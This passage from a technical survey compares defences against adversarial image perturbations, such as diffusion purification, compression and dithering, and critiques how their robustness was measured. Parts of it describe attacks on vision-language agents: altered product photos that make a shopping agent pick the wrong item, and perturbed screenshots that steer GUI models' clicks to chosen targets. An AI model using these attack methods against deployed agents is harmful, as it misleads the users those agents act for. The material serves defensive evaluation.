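| ImagenetTe | 9.6 | 1.7 | 11.3 | 3.6 | 22.3 |

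The total for CIFAR100 excludes the clean fine-tuning of the backbone. Adding it raises the total to 15.3 hours and reduces the saving from 59% to 22%. If the same run also trains the head, the total is 12.3 hours and the saving is 37%.

The table also doesn't show how much the extra hours of robust fine-tuning would improve accuracy, because Liu and colleagues report no accuracy for it on either dataset. Robust fine-tuning might also need less time than they allowed. Their settings permit up to 150 epochs, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues made CLIP robust in two epochs on the much larger ImageNet.

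CRoPD also saves memory during training because its auto-encoder is 6% of the backbone's size for small images and 28% for ImagenetTe.

### What the large backbone adds

A user could also adversarially train a small classifier on their own data instead of using a foundation model. Liu and colleagues tested a version of this by adversarially training CRoPD's encoder as a classifier. The classifier did much worse than CRoPD on both datasets. On ImagenetTe, it scored 66.1% on clean images and 41.6% under PGD-20, compared with 83.8% and 54.8% for CRoPD. They conclude that the foundation model and the contrastive loss justify CRoPD's longer training, which took 6.9 hours on CIFAR10, compared with 4.4 for the classifier.

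However, the encoder is a weak baseline. It is a transformer trained from scratch, and transformers usually need more data than convolutional networks to do well. The ResNet-18 that Cann and colleagues adversarially trained is a fairer comparison. All the results below are for CIFAR10, and the attacked column uses a 20-step PGD at 8/255:

| System | Clean (%) | Attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CRoPD's encoder alone, adversarially trained | 65.6 | 25.6 |
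| CRoPD with the 300-million-parameter backbone | 79.3 | 40.3 |
| RTFE with a frozen ResNet-18 | 75.9 | 49.9 |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 84.1 | 49.1 |

The ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, fewer than CRoPD's auto-encoder alone, yet it beats the complete CRoPD system by about five points on clean images and nine under attack. The gap would probably remain under AutoAttack, since Zhou, Wang and colleagues measured 44.1% accuracy under that attack for a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES. The two groups' PGD settings may differ slightly, but a user who only needs to classify images like these, and has 50,000 labelled examples, would do better without the foundation model.

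The foundation model's main advantage is learning a new task from few labels, but most of these experiments don't test this. Liu and colleagues trained the CIFAR10 head on the full labelled training set. With only 5,000 images for the auto-encoder, CRoPD kept just 8.4% accuracy under PGD-20, so it offers little to a user who has few images of any kind. It better suits someone with tens of thousands of unlabelled images and only a few hundred labels, who could train the auto-encoder but not a robust classifier. An experiment with few labels could test this by comparing CRoPD with a small classifier adversarially trained on the same images.

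## Diffusion models as purifiers

CRoPD gives substantial protection only after training on tens of thousands of images from the user's own task. A pretrained diffusion model needs no such training. Carlini and colleagues used one to certify a classifier's answers, which requires thousands of noisy copies of each image. DiffPure, introduced by Nie and colleagues in 2022, normally cleans each image once and gives no certificate. In the original tests it was about as robust as adversarial training, but stronger attacks have since cut its accuracy by a third or more.

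### How DiffPure works

DiffPure starts a diffusion model's generation process partway through, from a noisy version of the user's image:

1. The defender chooses a time t and adds the amount of noise that the diffusion model expects at that time, as in denoised smoothing. A larger t means more noise.
2. They run the diffusion model backwards from t to 0. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the image. The sampler subtracts part of this estimate and adds a little fresh noise.
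3. They pass the result to the frozen classifier.

The defender does not have to train anything, but the diffusion model has to suit the images. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, found that protection on an unfamiliar dataset depends on how closely that dataset resembles the diffusion model's training data.

Nie and colleagues prove that clean and attacked images become statistically more alike as the noise grows. A typical choice for CIFAR-10 is t = 100 out of 1,000 steps. On the standard schedule, this adds noise with a typical size of 43 grey levels, while the attacker changes each value by at most 8. The noise still doesn't hide the attack completely, because a change of 8 grey levels in all 3,072 values has an l2 length of about 443, about ten times the typical size of the noise in any one direction.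 The reverse steps therefore have to remove much of the perturbation.

### How much noise to add

The attack survives if the purifier adds too little noise. Liu and Wei (*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, 2025) attacked a DiffPure-style purifier on CIFAR10 at 8/255, with the attacker knowing the purifier's random numbers. Accuracy rose with the diffusion timestep t, from 0.1% at t = 10 to 8.6% at t = 50, 23.7% at t = 100 and 35.3% at t = 150.

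Too much noise makes the purifier erase content the classifier needs, and the diffusion model replaces it with something plausible but different. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a photograph of a panda. At one noise level, the kind of diffusion model that DiffPure uses lost fine details such as a bamboo stick. At four times that level, the panda was no longer recognisable. Nie and colleagues' proof doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't guarantee that the rebuilt image keeps the original's class. Belousov and colleagues found a similar loss when they put a high-noise purifier in front of DINOv2.

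### Why the first results were too high

DiffPure's reported accuracy on CIFAR10 was 70.64% under AutoAttack at 8/255, but the attack was weaker than it appeared, partly because of how its gradients were computed. The purifier runs a large network about a hundred times, and ordinary backpropagation has to store the intermediate values from every run, which can take more memory than a GPU has. To save memory, the evaluation used the adjoint method, which treats purification as a continuous differential equation and solves a second equation to estimate the gradient. The real purifier takes discrete steps, so the estimate isn't exact and the attack follows a slightly wrong direction.

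The purifier also draws fresh noise each time it runs, so a perturbation that works on one draw may fail on the next. Lee and Kim (2023) recommended PGD with expectation over transformation (EOT). According to Liu and Wei, Lee and Kim computed the PGD gradients through the whole purifier. Nguyen and colleagues also credit them with a "surrogate process" that uses less compute, in which the attacker runs the reverse process in fewer, longer steps.

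The table compares results for DiffPure with the same type of classifier, a WideResNet-28-10, on CIFAR10 at 8/255:

| Evaluation | Attack | Gradient | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure's developers (2022) | AutoAttack | Approximate (adjoint method) | 70.6 |
| Lee and Kim (2023) | PGD with EOT | Through the purification steps | 46.8 |
| Du and colleagues (2026), one purified copy | PGD with adaptive steps and EOT over 20 draws | Exact | 45.7 |
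| Du and colleagues (2026), average of 50 copies | The same | Exact | 42.8 |

Most of the drop had therefore appeared by 2023, and exact gradients lowered the figure only a little further. They mattered more for a version of the purifier built on a discrete diffusion model. Du and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 35.3% with exact gradients. When they re-ran an earlier attack, DiffAttack, and scored it the same way, accuracy was 67.7%. Both figures average 50 purified copies.

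Adversarial training now looks clearly stronger on this benchmark. The best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison had 63.4% accuracy under AutoAttack and 87.5% on clean images.

DiffBreak, an attack from 2025, limits LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, instead of capping the change to each pixel value. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, ran it on ImageNet photographs with an LPIPS limit of 0.0258. They took gradients through a small diffusion purifier with three denoising steps and then tested the images on DiffPure, where the attack succeeded 53% of the time.

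### Exact gradients by recomputation

Du and colleagues make exact gradients affordable with gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by doing some of the computation twice. Their attack works as follows:

1. The attacker runs the purifier forwards. They save the image and the random noise at each step, and discard everything else that the network computed.
2. They start from the gradient of the loss with respect to the final, purified image.
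3. They take the saved image from one step earlier, run that single step again with the same noise, and use the chain rule to carry the gradient back through it.
4. They discard the intermediate values again and repeat this for each earlier step until they reach the original image.

If one network run produces 1 GB of intermediate values, ordinary backpropagation through 100 steps needs 100 GB. With recomputation, the attacker needs 1 GB at a time, plus about 2.5 MB for the saved CIFAR10 images and noise. If a forward pass and the backward pass to the image each take one unit of compute, recomputation raises the compute from two units to three. The attacker gets the true gradient for those random draws because each repeated step is identical to the original.

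The attack is still slow. With 100 attack steps, 20 random draws and 100 denoising steps, a single image takes 200,000 backward passes through the diffusion network. DiffAttack had already used a related memory-saving method in 2023, but it also added a loss on the purifier's intermediate images. Du and colleagues attribute its weaker results to that loss.

Random defences can also make an attack look stronger than it is. Suppose an attacked image has a 10% chance of being misclassified each time it is purified. An evaluator who tests it after each of 20 attack steps, and counts the attack as successful at the first error, will report success 88% of the time. Du and colleagues avoid this by saving the attacked images and testing them separately with new random draws. Averaging the classifier's scores over 50 purified copies makes the answer nearly deterministic. For DiffPure, this raised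 clean accuracy from 89.0% to 93.3% but lowered accuracy under attack by three percentage points, probably because some attacked images had been classified correctly by chance.

### How much of the robustness comes from randomness

EOT handles randomness by attacking the average over many draws, but the defender uses only one draw for each answer. Liu and Wei therefore compare it to a transfer attack, in which the attacker optimises against one system and tests on another. To measure the effect, they fixed the random numbers and gave the attacker the same ones that the purifier would use:

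| Dataset and budget | Fresh randomness, no EOT (%) | Fresh randomness, EOT (%) | Fixed, known randomness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 8/255 | 71.9 | 59.3 | 23.7 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 63.7 | 59.0 | 29.5 |

The CIFAR10 attacks use PGD, while the ImageNet attacks use BPDA. Another group that also controlled the randomness measured 16.8% on CIFAR10.

Liu and Wei explain the gap with a geometric model. They picture all perturbations of a given size as points on a sphere, and the harmful ones as a cap centred on the strongest attack. A perturbation causes an error only if it lies close enough to that attack. To test this, they gradually turned random perturbations towards the strongest attack, using 1,000 images and an undefended classifier. For most images, accuracy dropped sharply over a narrow range of angles.

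The most effective perturbation against the purifier differs from one random draw to the next. Perturbations optimised for two different draws had an average cosine similarity of 0.08. Perturbations made with EOT had a higher similarity, 0.17, to the best attack on a given draw, but the two were still nearly perpendicular. Accuracy was lower under attacks with higher similarity, though Liu and Wei have no measurements between 0.2 and 1.

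They count only the accuracy under fixed randomness as genuine robustness, which may be too strict for a deployed system. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, the defender can keep freshly drawn random numbers secret, and an attacker who doesn't know them needs one perturbation that works on many draws. Accuracy against the best such perturbation probably lies between 23.7% and 59.3% on CIFAR10. A better attack would bring the measured accuracy closer to the true value.

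Secrecy also protects the system less if the attacker can try again. If the system classifies an attacked image correctly on 80% of draws, an attacker who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of causing at least one error.

### How purification compresses small changes

Liu and Wei found that purifying an attacked image moves it further from the clean one. On CIFAR10, the average l2 distance between the two rose from 1.08 to 3.64. Most of this movement comes from details that the diffusion model redraws at random.

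With the random numbers fixed, an image and its slightly altered versions all move in nearly the same direction, and they end up closer together. The average distance from their centre shrank from 1.00 to 0.24. Liu and Wei measure this with the compression rate

‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖

where f is the purifier with fixed random numbers and η is a small random perturbation. A rate of 0.25 means that the purifier shrinks the perturbation to a quarter of its length. They compared three versions of the purifier on CIFAR10: the standard one, one that skips the initial noise and runs only the reverse steps, and DDIM, which adds no fresh noise during those steps. Accuracy is under attack with known randomness, and the rows run from the weakest compression to the strongest:

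| Version of the purifier | Time t | Compression rate | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM | 50 | 0.364 | 2.2 |
| Standard | 50 | 0.299 | 8.6 |
| DDIM | 100 | 0.281 | 10.9 |
| Reverse only | 50 | 0.248 | 18.5 |
| DDIM | 150 | 0.241 | 15.6 |
| Standard | 100 | 0.231 | 23.7 |
| Standard | 150 | 0.201 | 35.3 |
| Reverse only | 100 | 0.195 | 34.9 |
| Reverse only | 150 | 0.177 | 43.0 |

The three versions follow nearly the same curve, so the compression rate predicts robustness better than t does. Measuring it also takes little compute, because it requires no gradients.

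The frozen classifier still has to withstand whatever change remains after purification. At a compression rate of 0.23, a perturbation of 8/255 shrinks to about 1.8/255. Cann and colleagues' undefended ResNet-18 kept only 19% accuracy at 2/255, so the purified system's score of 23.7% isn't surprising. The comparison is rough because an attacker can look for perturbations that the purifier compresses less than random ones.

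### Why BPDA fails on diffusion purifiers

BPDA with the identity function worked well against JPEG because JPEG's output stays close to its input. Wang and colleagues found that, on clean images, filters and compression mostly preserve the input, while diffusion purifiers change it substantially. The identity is therefore a poor approximation of how a diffusion purifier's output responds to a small change in its input. Other published results for DiffPure fit this explanation. On CIFAR10 at 8/255, it kept 81.5% accuracy under BPDA with EOT, but 46.8% when Lee and Kim attacked it using the purifier's own gradients.

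An attacker doesn't need the exact purifier either. Wang and colleagues ran PGD with EOT through a DDIM purifier with only three denoising steps and then tested the images on eight other purifiers. All of them protected the same ResNet-50, whose weights the attacker knew. The budget was 4/255, and the table gives success rates for five of the eight:

| Purifier under attack | PGD on the classifier alone (%) | BPDA with EOT (%) | PGD with EOT through DDIM (%) |
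|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 31.4 | 77.6 | 94.2 |
| JPEG | 19.4 | 54.2 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 6.0 | 15.8 | 63.6 |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 6.0 | 22.6 | 69.6 |
| SSNI | 6.2 | 64.0 | 91.2 |

Divide-and-Conquer (DC) and SSNI are diffusion purifiers from 2025 that adjust the noise to the image. The attack used DDIM as a stand-in for the target purifier and took 2.3 minutes per image. A mean filter was a much worse stand-in, and attacks made through it fooled DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. Keeping the choice of diffusion purifier secret therefore does little to protect a public backbone.

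### Realistic image compression

A compression model also discards detail and rebuilds the image, usually with much less compute than a diffusion model. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel et al., 2025) studies how the robustness of compression models depends on their realism, defined as how closely the rebuilt images match natural images as a group. A realistic model generates plausible texture to replace what compression removed. For example, a tree keeps its leaves, although their exact pattern may change.

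They attacked a range of compression models with four adaptive methods as well as ordinary white-box PGD:

- BPDA with the identity as the substitute
- BPDA with a U-net that they had trained to imitate the compression model
- an attack that makes the rebuilt image as different as possible from the input
- an attack that uses gradients from the same model at a different realism setting.

White-box PGD and the U-net version were the most effective attacks. The table shows a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet under the most effective attack on each type of model. MRIC was tested only against PGD.

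| Compression model | 4/255, low realism (%) | 4/255, high realism (%) | 8/255, low realism (%) | 8/255, high realism (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior / HiFiC | 1.0 | 11.8 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| MRIC | 26.7 | 39.0 | 12.2 | 21.1 |
| CRDR | 16.3 | 34.5 | 8.6 | 21.2 |
| JPEG | 5.2 | – | 0.2 | – |

MRIC and CRDR give the clearest evidence, because each is a single network with an adjustable realism setting. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism itself makes these models harder to attack and that gradient masking doesn't explain the difference. The models are deterministic, so randomness can't explain it either.

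However, the attacks used only ten PGD steps unless stated otherwise, and longer attacks might lower these figures, as they did for CRoPD. At 16/255, no realistic model kept more than 8%. Räber and colleagues left out diffusion models because attacking them at this scale would take too much compute.

### NADD and other faster purifiers

Lee and Kim also proposed their own purifier, which adds and removes noise in several rounds. It was more robust than DiffPure in their tests, but Räber and colleagues object that Lee and Kim tested it only with the attack that had broken DiffPure, not one designed for the new defence. It is also very slow, taking 47 seconds per ImageNet image.

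NADD, or Noise Amplified Diffusion Defence, is much faster. Nguyen and colleagues built it on a newer diffusion model that needs fewer steps. It adds more noise than DiffPure and then prevents the image from drifting too far:

1. The purifier picks a target close to the image it received. The target lies in a random direction, at a distance between a chosen minimum and maximum, so the possible targets form a ring around the image.
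2. At each reverse step, the purifier mixes the diffusion model's usual update with a pull towards the target. The pull weakens as the noise decreases.
3. Before the end, the pull stops, and the diffusion model finishes alone.

Pulling the image being purified towards the received image is risky because the received image may contain an attack. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the pull on throughout, accuracy under attack fell almost to zero because the purifier rebuilt the perturbation. They also prove that, with suitable settings, the image being purified is likely to be within the maximum distance of the input when the pull stops. This limits how much content the purifier can lose, but it doesn't guarantee correct classification.

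Their comparison uses CIFAR10 at 8/255 for accuracy and ImageNet images on one H100 GPU for speed:

| Defence | Clean (%) | PGD with EOT (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Seconds per ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.1 | 46.8 | 63.1 | 4.13 |
| Lee and Kim's purifier, eight rounds | 90.2 | 55.8 | 70.5 | 46.98 |
| NADD | 90.2 | 59.5 | 71.1 | 1.08 |
| Best adversarially trained classifier | 87.5 | 66.0 | 63.4 | none added |

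Adversarial training leads NADD by 63.4% to 59.5% when each defence faces the stronger attack against it. Nguyen and colleagues say that NADD beats adversarial training under AutoAttack, but AutoAttack was the weaker attack on all three purifiers.

The same problem affects their ImageNet results. NADD scored 44.2% at 4/255, compared with 42.2% for Lee and Kim's purifier and 39.1% for the best adversarially trained model in the comparison. These figures are for AutoAttack, and PGD with EOT might reduce the purifiers' scores further. Nguyen and colleagues tested 512 images, so NADD's two-point lead over Lee and Kim's purifier could also be due to chance.

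Nguyen and colleagues write that NADD doesn't rely on obscuring gradients, but they also suggest that extra noise helps by deceiving white-box attacks. A test with known random numbers, like Liu and Wei's, would measure how much robustness remains without that effect. Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks tailored to the noise and the correction step to future research.

*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a different way to speed up purification. The method smooths the image with an anti-aliasing filter, then restores the detail with a diffusion model trained to turn blurred images into sharp ones (super-resolution). "Gradient-free" means that the defender computes no gradients during purification, unlike in some earlier methods. The paper reports an average speed-up of 44 times over existing diffusion purifiers.

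They also found that converting AutoAttack's adversarial examples on ImageNet back to ordinary image files, which store whole-number pixel values, made about 38% of them stop working. The filter raised accuracy to 55.9%. The 38% reflects a weakness in the attack, since an attacker can account for rounding while computing the perturbation.

### Purifying what a vision-language agent sees

Most tests of diffusion purifiers use small photographs of a single object. A software agent that shops online has to read a whole screen, where a few letters or one product photo may determine what it does. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) tested purifiers in front of an unchanged vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on two such tasks. In the first, the model answers questions about text in photographs. In the second, it has to choose the product the user asked for from five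 on a 960-by-540-pixel page. Each task involves a single decision, not a sequence of actions.

Diffusion models usually take images of a fixed size. DC's original software shrinks the input to 256 by 256 pixels, which lowered accuracy on the text questions by 35.7 points even without an attack. To avoid this, Lin and colleagues cut the full-size image into overlapping tiles, purified each one and blended them back together. They also shortened DC's denoising from 200 steps to four. The loss in accuracy was then 4.0 points with a majority vote over 20 purified copies, and 10.8 points when they averaged the scores of four copies. The second figure is about the same as with the 200-step version.

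The four-step purifier took 1.05 seconds per copy of a shop page, compared with 45.57 seconds for the original. A photograph with text took 1.41 seconds per copy, so a vote over 20 copies would take about 28 seconds if the copies ran one after another.

On the shop pages, the attacker altered the photo of a wrong product to make the agent choose it. The budget was 64/255, which is clearly visible but leaves the product recognisable. Some of the perturbations were also built to survive JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur. Lin and colleagues compared DC with simple transformations that cost no more clean accuracy, first against an attacker who didn't know about the defence and then against one who did:

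| Defence | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Unaware attacker (%) | Adaptive attacker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| One noise level for the whole page | 4.0 | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| Four-step DC | 3.0 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| Four-step DC with more noise | 5.3 | 89.2 | 80.8 |

These results come from 60 attacked pages, so most of the accuracies could be off by ten points or more, but the gap between DC and JPEG is much larger than that. The gap also appeared with a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and on 273 new pages, where DC scored 83.2% against the unaware attacker and the best simple transformation scored 44.0%.

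Much of DC's design was unnecessary here. DC adds more noise to the parts of the image that an attention map picks out, but removing the map made no clear difference. SSNI estimates a noise level for each image. Against the attacker unaware of the defence, it scored 56.7%, while a fixed noise level with the same loss of accuracy on clean images scored 75.0%. SSNI's estimator does not distinguish visible, smooth perturbations from ordinary image content, so SSNI adds too little noise.

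Purifying only part of the page doesn't help. When Lin and colleagues purified only the product photos, clean accuracy fell as much as when they purified everything, because the agent relies on those photos. On the text task, attacks confined to the strokes of the letters succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 5% for attacks on an equal area without text.

The adaptive attack ran for 60 iterations and computed gradients through the defence, averaging each over two noise draws. The protocol checks the attack by continuing it to 180 iterations to see whether it had finished improving, and by looking for accuracy that rises with the budget, a sign of gradient masking. Lin and colleagues treat the adaptive figures for diffusion purifiers as upper limits on robust accuracy. This caution matters most for the 80.8% figure, because extra noise can remove more of the perturbation but can also make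 a two-draw gradient less reliable. Repeating the attack with known random numbers would help separate these two effects.

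## Dithering and blur in front of DINOv2 and PaliGemma

Diffusion purifiers run a large neural network on every image. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov and colleagues study a much simpler pre-processor that reduces the image to a few shades and then blurs it. It needs no training, and they tested it on six tasks without changing the weights of DINOv2 or PaliGemma. It works well against an attacker who doesn't account for it. They report that it also withstands an attacker who knows about it, but their adaptive attack probably left out the blur.

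### Rounding to three levels

The simplest way to reduce the number of shades is to round each pixel value to the nearest of K evenly spaced levels. With K = 3, the levels are 0, 127.5 and 255, and the thresholds between them are 63.75 and 191.25. An attacker with a budget of 3/255 can move a value to another level only if the value is within 3 of a threshold.

If the values are spread evenly, 12 out of 255 grey levels (4.7%) are close enough to a rounding threshold for the attacker to flip them, or about 7,000 values in a 224 by 224 colour image. Rounding removes the attacker's changes to all the others. But each flip moves a value by half the range, more than 40 times the attacker's budget. If all 7,000 flipped, the change would have an l2 length of about 42, compared with at most 4.6 before rounding.

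Much of an attacker's pattern turns into scattered noise if they ignore the rounding, because they don't choose which values flip. If they account for it, they can concentrate on the 7,000 values that matter.

With more levels, more values can flip, but each flip is smaller. At K = 20, an attacker can flip about 45% of the values, each by 13 grey levels, so the rounded image follows the perturbation more closely.

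### How dithering changes this

Floyd–Steinberg dithering dates from 1976 and can imitate shades of grey using only black and white dots. It works through the image from left to right and top to bottom, treating each colour channel separately:

1. Round the current value to the nearest of the K levels.
2. Calculate the error, which is the value before rounding minus the value after it.
3. Add 7/16 of the error to the pixel on the right, 3/16 to the one below and to the left, 5/16 to the one directly below, and 1/16 to the one below and to the right.

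Suppose that every pixel in a row has the value 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, the allowed levels are 0, 0.5 and 1, and dithering passes each pixel's whole rounding error to the next pixel on the right. Plain rounding would set every pixel to 0.5, but dithering repeats the pattern 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, which keeps the average at 0.30.

Suppose an attacker raises every value to 0.31. Plain rounding removes this change completely. With dithering, the first eight pixels stay the same, but the ninth and tenth swap values because the small changes build up in the error until they flip a pixel.

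Dithering has no fixed band of vulnerable values, because each pixel's rounding also depends on the errors it receives from earlier pixels. Flipping one pixel's rounding changes the error it passes on, which can flip later pixels. Local averages still follow the input, so a perturbation that brightens a whole region still brightens it after dithering, while the dither pattern obscures one that alternates from pixel to pixel.

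The optional blur replaces each value with a weighted average of the 9 by 9 square around it, which turns the dots back into intermediate shades. With two levels, DINOv2 classified 27.5% of clean dithered images correctly without the blur and 89.3% with it. Blurring doesn't help after plain rounding, which has already discarded the shades. At K = 3, blurring the rounded images lowered clean accuracy from 85.9% to 76.4%.

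Lo and Patel (2021) had already used two-level dithering as a defence in *Error Diffusion Halftoning Against Adversarial Examples*, but they trained a small classifier to recognise the dithered images. A frozen backbone can't be trained this way, so the dithering has to produce images that the backbone can already recognise.

### Results against an unaware attacker

Belousov and colleagues used three attacks, each with a perturbation budget of 3/255 and 50 steps. The table gives results for the smallest DINOv2 model under the strongest attack, the Structure Invariant Attack (SIA), which searches for perturbations that survive image transformations. In this test, the attacker does not take the pre-processor into account.

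| Pre-processor | Classification, clean (%) | Classification, SIA (%) | Segmentation, clean (%) | Segmentation, SIA (%) | Depth error, clean | Depth error, SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.89 | 0.39 | 79.26 | 21.26 | 0.55 | 4.11 |
| JPEG | 94.63 | 2.75 | 78.56 | 25.63 | 0.57 | 3.62 |
| High-noise diffusion | 80.60 | 79.42 | 61.30 | 61.51 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Blur alone | 90.83 | 69.72 | 71.16 | 57.53 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
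| Rounding, K = 3 | 85.85 | 65.66 | 64.08 | 51.96 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Dithering, K = 3 | 91.74 | 75.23 | 72.97 | 60.83 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Dithering, K = 3, with blur | 90.83 | 79.55 | 72.12 | 64.58 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Dithering with blur protects classification as well as high-noise diffusion does, and it lowers clean accuracy by 4 points instead of 14. Without the blur, accuracy under attack depends heavily on the number of levels, K. Under SIA, it was 6.4% at K = 8 and below 1% at K = 20.

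Much of the protection comes from the blur, which scores 69.7% by itself. For image retrieval, blur alone scores higher than three-level dithering with blur, at 82.1% versus 77.1% on clean images and 75.1% versus 71.7% under SIA. Belousov and colleagues say that tuning the blur for retrieval raises the scores for dithering with blur to 85.7% and 77.3%, but they don't report tuning the blur-only defence in the same way.

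They also count dithering as best or second best in 15 of 16 comparisons. That count favours dithering, which can use the best of 18 colour settings in each comparison, while most other methods have only one setting.

### PaliGemma

For PaliGemma, the attacker targets only the image encoder's features, as Pulfer and colleagues did. The table shows the accuracy of PaliGemma's answers to three kinds of question about an image:

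| Pre-processor | Yes/no, clean (%) | Yes/no, SIA (%) | Number, clean (%) | Number, SIA (%) | Other, clean (%) | Other, SIA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9 | 71.0 | 72.7 | 32.4 | 77.1 | 32.7 |
| High-noise diffusion | 82.5 | 82.3 | 43.1 | 42.7 | 50.9 | 50.4 |
| Blur alone | 91.0 | 87.9 | 56.9 | 52.1 | 66.9 | 61.5 |
| Dithering, K = 3 | 92.3 | 88.3 | 62.9 | 55.9 | 69.2 | 62.2 |
| Dithering, K = 3, with blur | 90.9 | 88.0 | 56.8 | 52.1 | 66.9 | 61.7 |

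Dithering makes almost no difference once the image is blurred. Dithering without blur does better on every kind of question, with and without an attack. Blur is especially harmful on questions with numerical answers, lowering scores by 16 points on clean images, probably because it merges small objects. Captions follow a similar pattern. On SPICE, a measure of caption quality, dithering with blur scores 18.7 on clean images and 16.6 under SIA, while blur alone scores 18.8 and 16.5. The undefended model scores 24.9 and 5.8.

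### Larger backbones

Belousov and colleagues tested larger versions of DINOv2 on image retrieval only, against attackers who ignored the defence:

| DINOv2 version | No defence, clean (%) | K = 3, clean (%) | K = 3, SIA (%) | K = 3 with blur, clean (%) | K = 3 with blur, SIA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (21 million parameters) | 84.5 | 77.1 | 72.0 | 77.1 | 71.7 |
| Base (86 million) | 88.2 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 85.4 | 83.9 |
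| Large (300 million) | 88.9 | 88.6 | 88.9 | 89.4 | 83.2 |

Size alone gives no protection, since all three models score below 2% under SIA without a defence. But dithering lowers the large model's clean performance by only 0.3 points, compared with 7.3 for the small one. High-noise diffusion hurt large and small models about equally.

On the large model, adding the blur lowers the score under attack by almost six points but slightly raises the score on clean images. Belousov and colleagues suggest that the blur removes detail this model could have used, but that should lower the clean score too. The perturbation may instead survive in the local averages, and the blur may remove the dither noise that was hiding it.

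### The adaptive test

Dithering has no useful gradient, so the adaptive attacker in *Dithering Defense* uses a straight-through estimator, which is BPDA with the identity function as the substitute. At each step, the attacker first reduces the image to a chosen number of levels, either every time or with a probability of one half. The rest of the attack is unchanged. Belousov and colleagues tried five numbers of levels with each probability and report the lowest accuracy among the ten combinations:

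| Pre-processor | SIA, unaware (%) | SIA, "informed" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blur alone | 69.72 | 67.37 |
| Dithering, K = 4 | 55.44 | 45.87 |
| Dithering, K = 3 | 75.23 | 69.33 |
| Dithering, K = 3, with blur | 79.55 | 77.33 |

Belousov and colleagues conclude that the blur acts as a second line of defence. However, the attack was least effective when its dithering most closely matched the defence's. When the attacker always reduced the image to three levels, as the defence does, accuracy with dithering and blur was 89.91%, barely below the 90.83% on clean images. Knowing the defence should help an attacker, so this result suggests that the attack failed.

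Belousov and colleagues think constant quantisation restricts the gradients too much. Another possible cause is that each small step rearranges the dither pattern, so the gradient keeps changing direction. An attacker could try averaging the gradient over several slightly different patterns, as in expectation over transformation (EOT).

The attack also seems not to have included the blur. Blur is a fixed weighted average, so an attacker can compute its exact gradient and run ordinary PGD through it. If the attack had done this, accuracy with blur alone would probably have been lower than 67%. Lo and Patel attacked through a blur on CIFAR10 at 8/255, and accuracy fell to 0.20% after five steps. Their images were much smaller and their perturbation budget was larger, so the comparison is only suggestive.

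The published description of the attack supports this inference, as it mentions quantisation followed by the original attack, but no blur. The earlier attack in Belousov and colleagues' *Beyond Classification* has a similar structure, with a denoising step followed by SIA's random transformations, which don't include blur either. High-noise diffusion also kept 77.98% under the "informed" attack, although the same group had reduced it to 64.5% with PGD through the denoiser. The attacker appears to have always prepared for dithering, whatever the defence was. The paper's code should show whether this is right.

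Including the blur could change the attack considerably. If a perturbation consists of one-pixel-wide stripes alternating between +3 and −3 grey levels, the blur reduces their amplitude to about 0.15 grey levels. If the attacker instead raises a whole region by 3 grey levels, the blur leaves the change intact except near the edges. PGD through the blur would tend to produce such smooth changes, which also survive dithering.

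The blur may make the defence easier to attack. Dithering preserves local averages, so a dithered and blurred image looks much like one that has only been blurred. The blur's exact gradient should therefore be a good substitute for the gradient of the two steps together. A proper test would run the real dithering and blur in the forward pass, then treat the dithering as the identity and use the blur's exact gradient in the backward pass.

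Dithering may still add some protection. When Lo and Patel attacked their two-level version using BPDA, accuracy was 9.5%, compared with 0.01% for the undefended classifier. But 9.5% is far below 77%, and a longer attack might have lowered it further. Until someone runs a similar test on DINOv2, the 77.33% is best read as accuracy against an attacker who knows only part of the defence.

### Blur and JPEG on screenshots

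Simple transformations have also done well on GUI-grounding models, a newer kind of model that takes a screenshot and an instruction, such as "open the settings", and outputs the coordinates of the place to click. *MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) attacked two such models, OS-Atlas and UGround, with full access to their weights and a perturbation budget of 16/255.

Their attack exploits the way these models write coordinates, one digit at a time on a scale from 0 to 1,000. An error of one in the hundreds digit moves the click by 100 units, while the same error in the last digit moves it by one. To force a click on a chosen button, the attacker therefore weights the hundreds digit 100 times as heavily as the last digit in the loss. To cause any wrong click, the attacker maximises the distance between the correct position and the average position implied by the digit probabilities.

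Ran and Zhao then applied mild JPEG compression (quality 75) or a small blur (3 by 3 pixels) to the finished adversarial screenshots:

| Model | Pre-processor | Clean accuracy (%) | Any wrong click (%) | Click on chosen target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas | None | 84.20 | 75.07 | 44.86 |
| OS-Atlas | JPEG | 79.25 | 19.61 | 4.55 |
| OS-Atlas | Blur | 80.82 | 20.92 | 3.12 |
| UGround | None | 88.29 | 72.93 | 62.67 |
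| UGround | JPEG | 87.50 | 16.83 | 3.75 |
| UGround | Blur | 87.66 | 13.09 | 2.25 |

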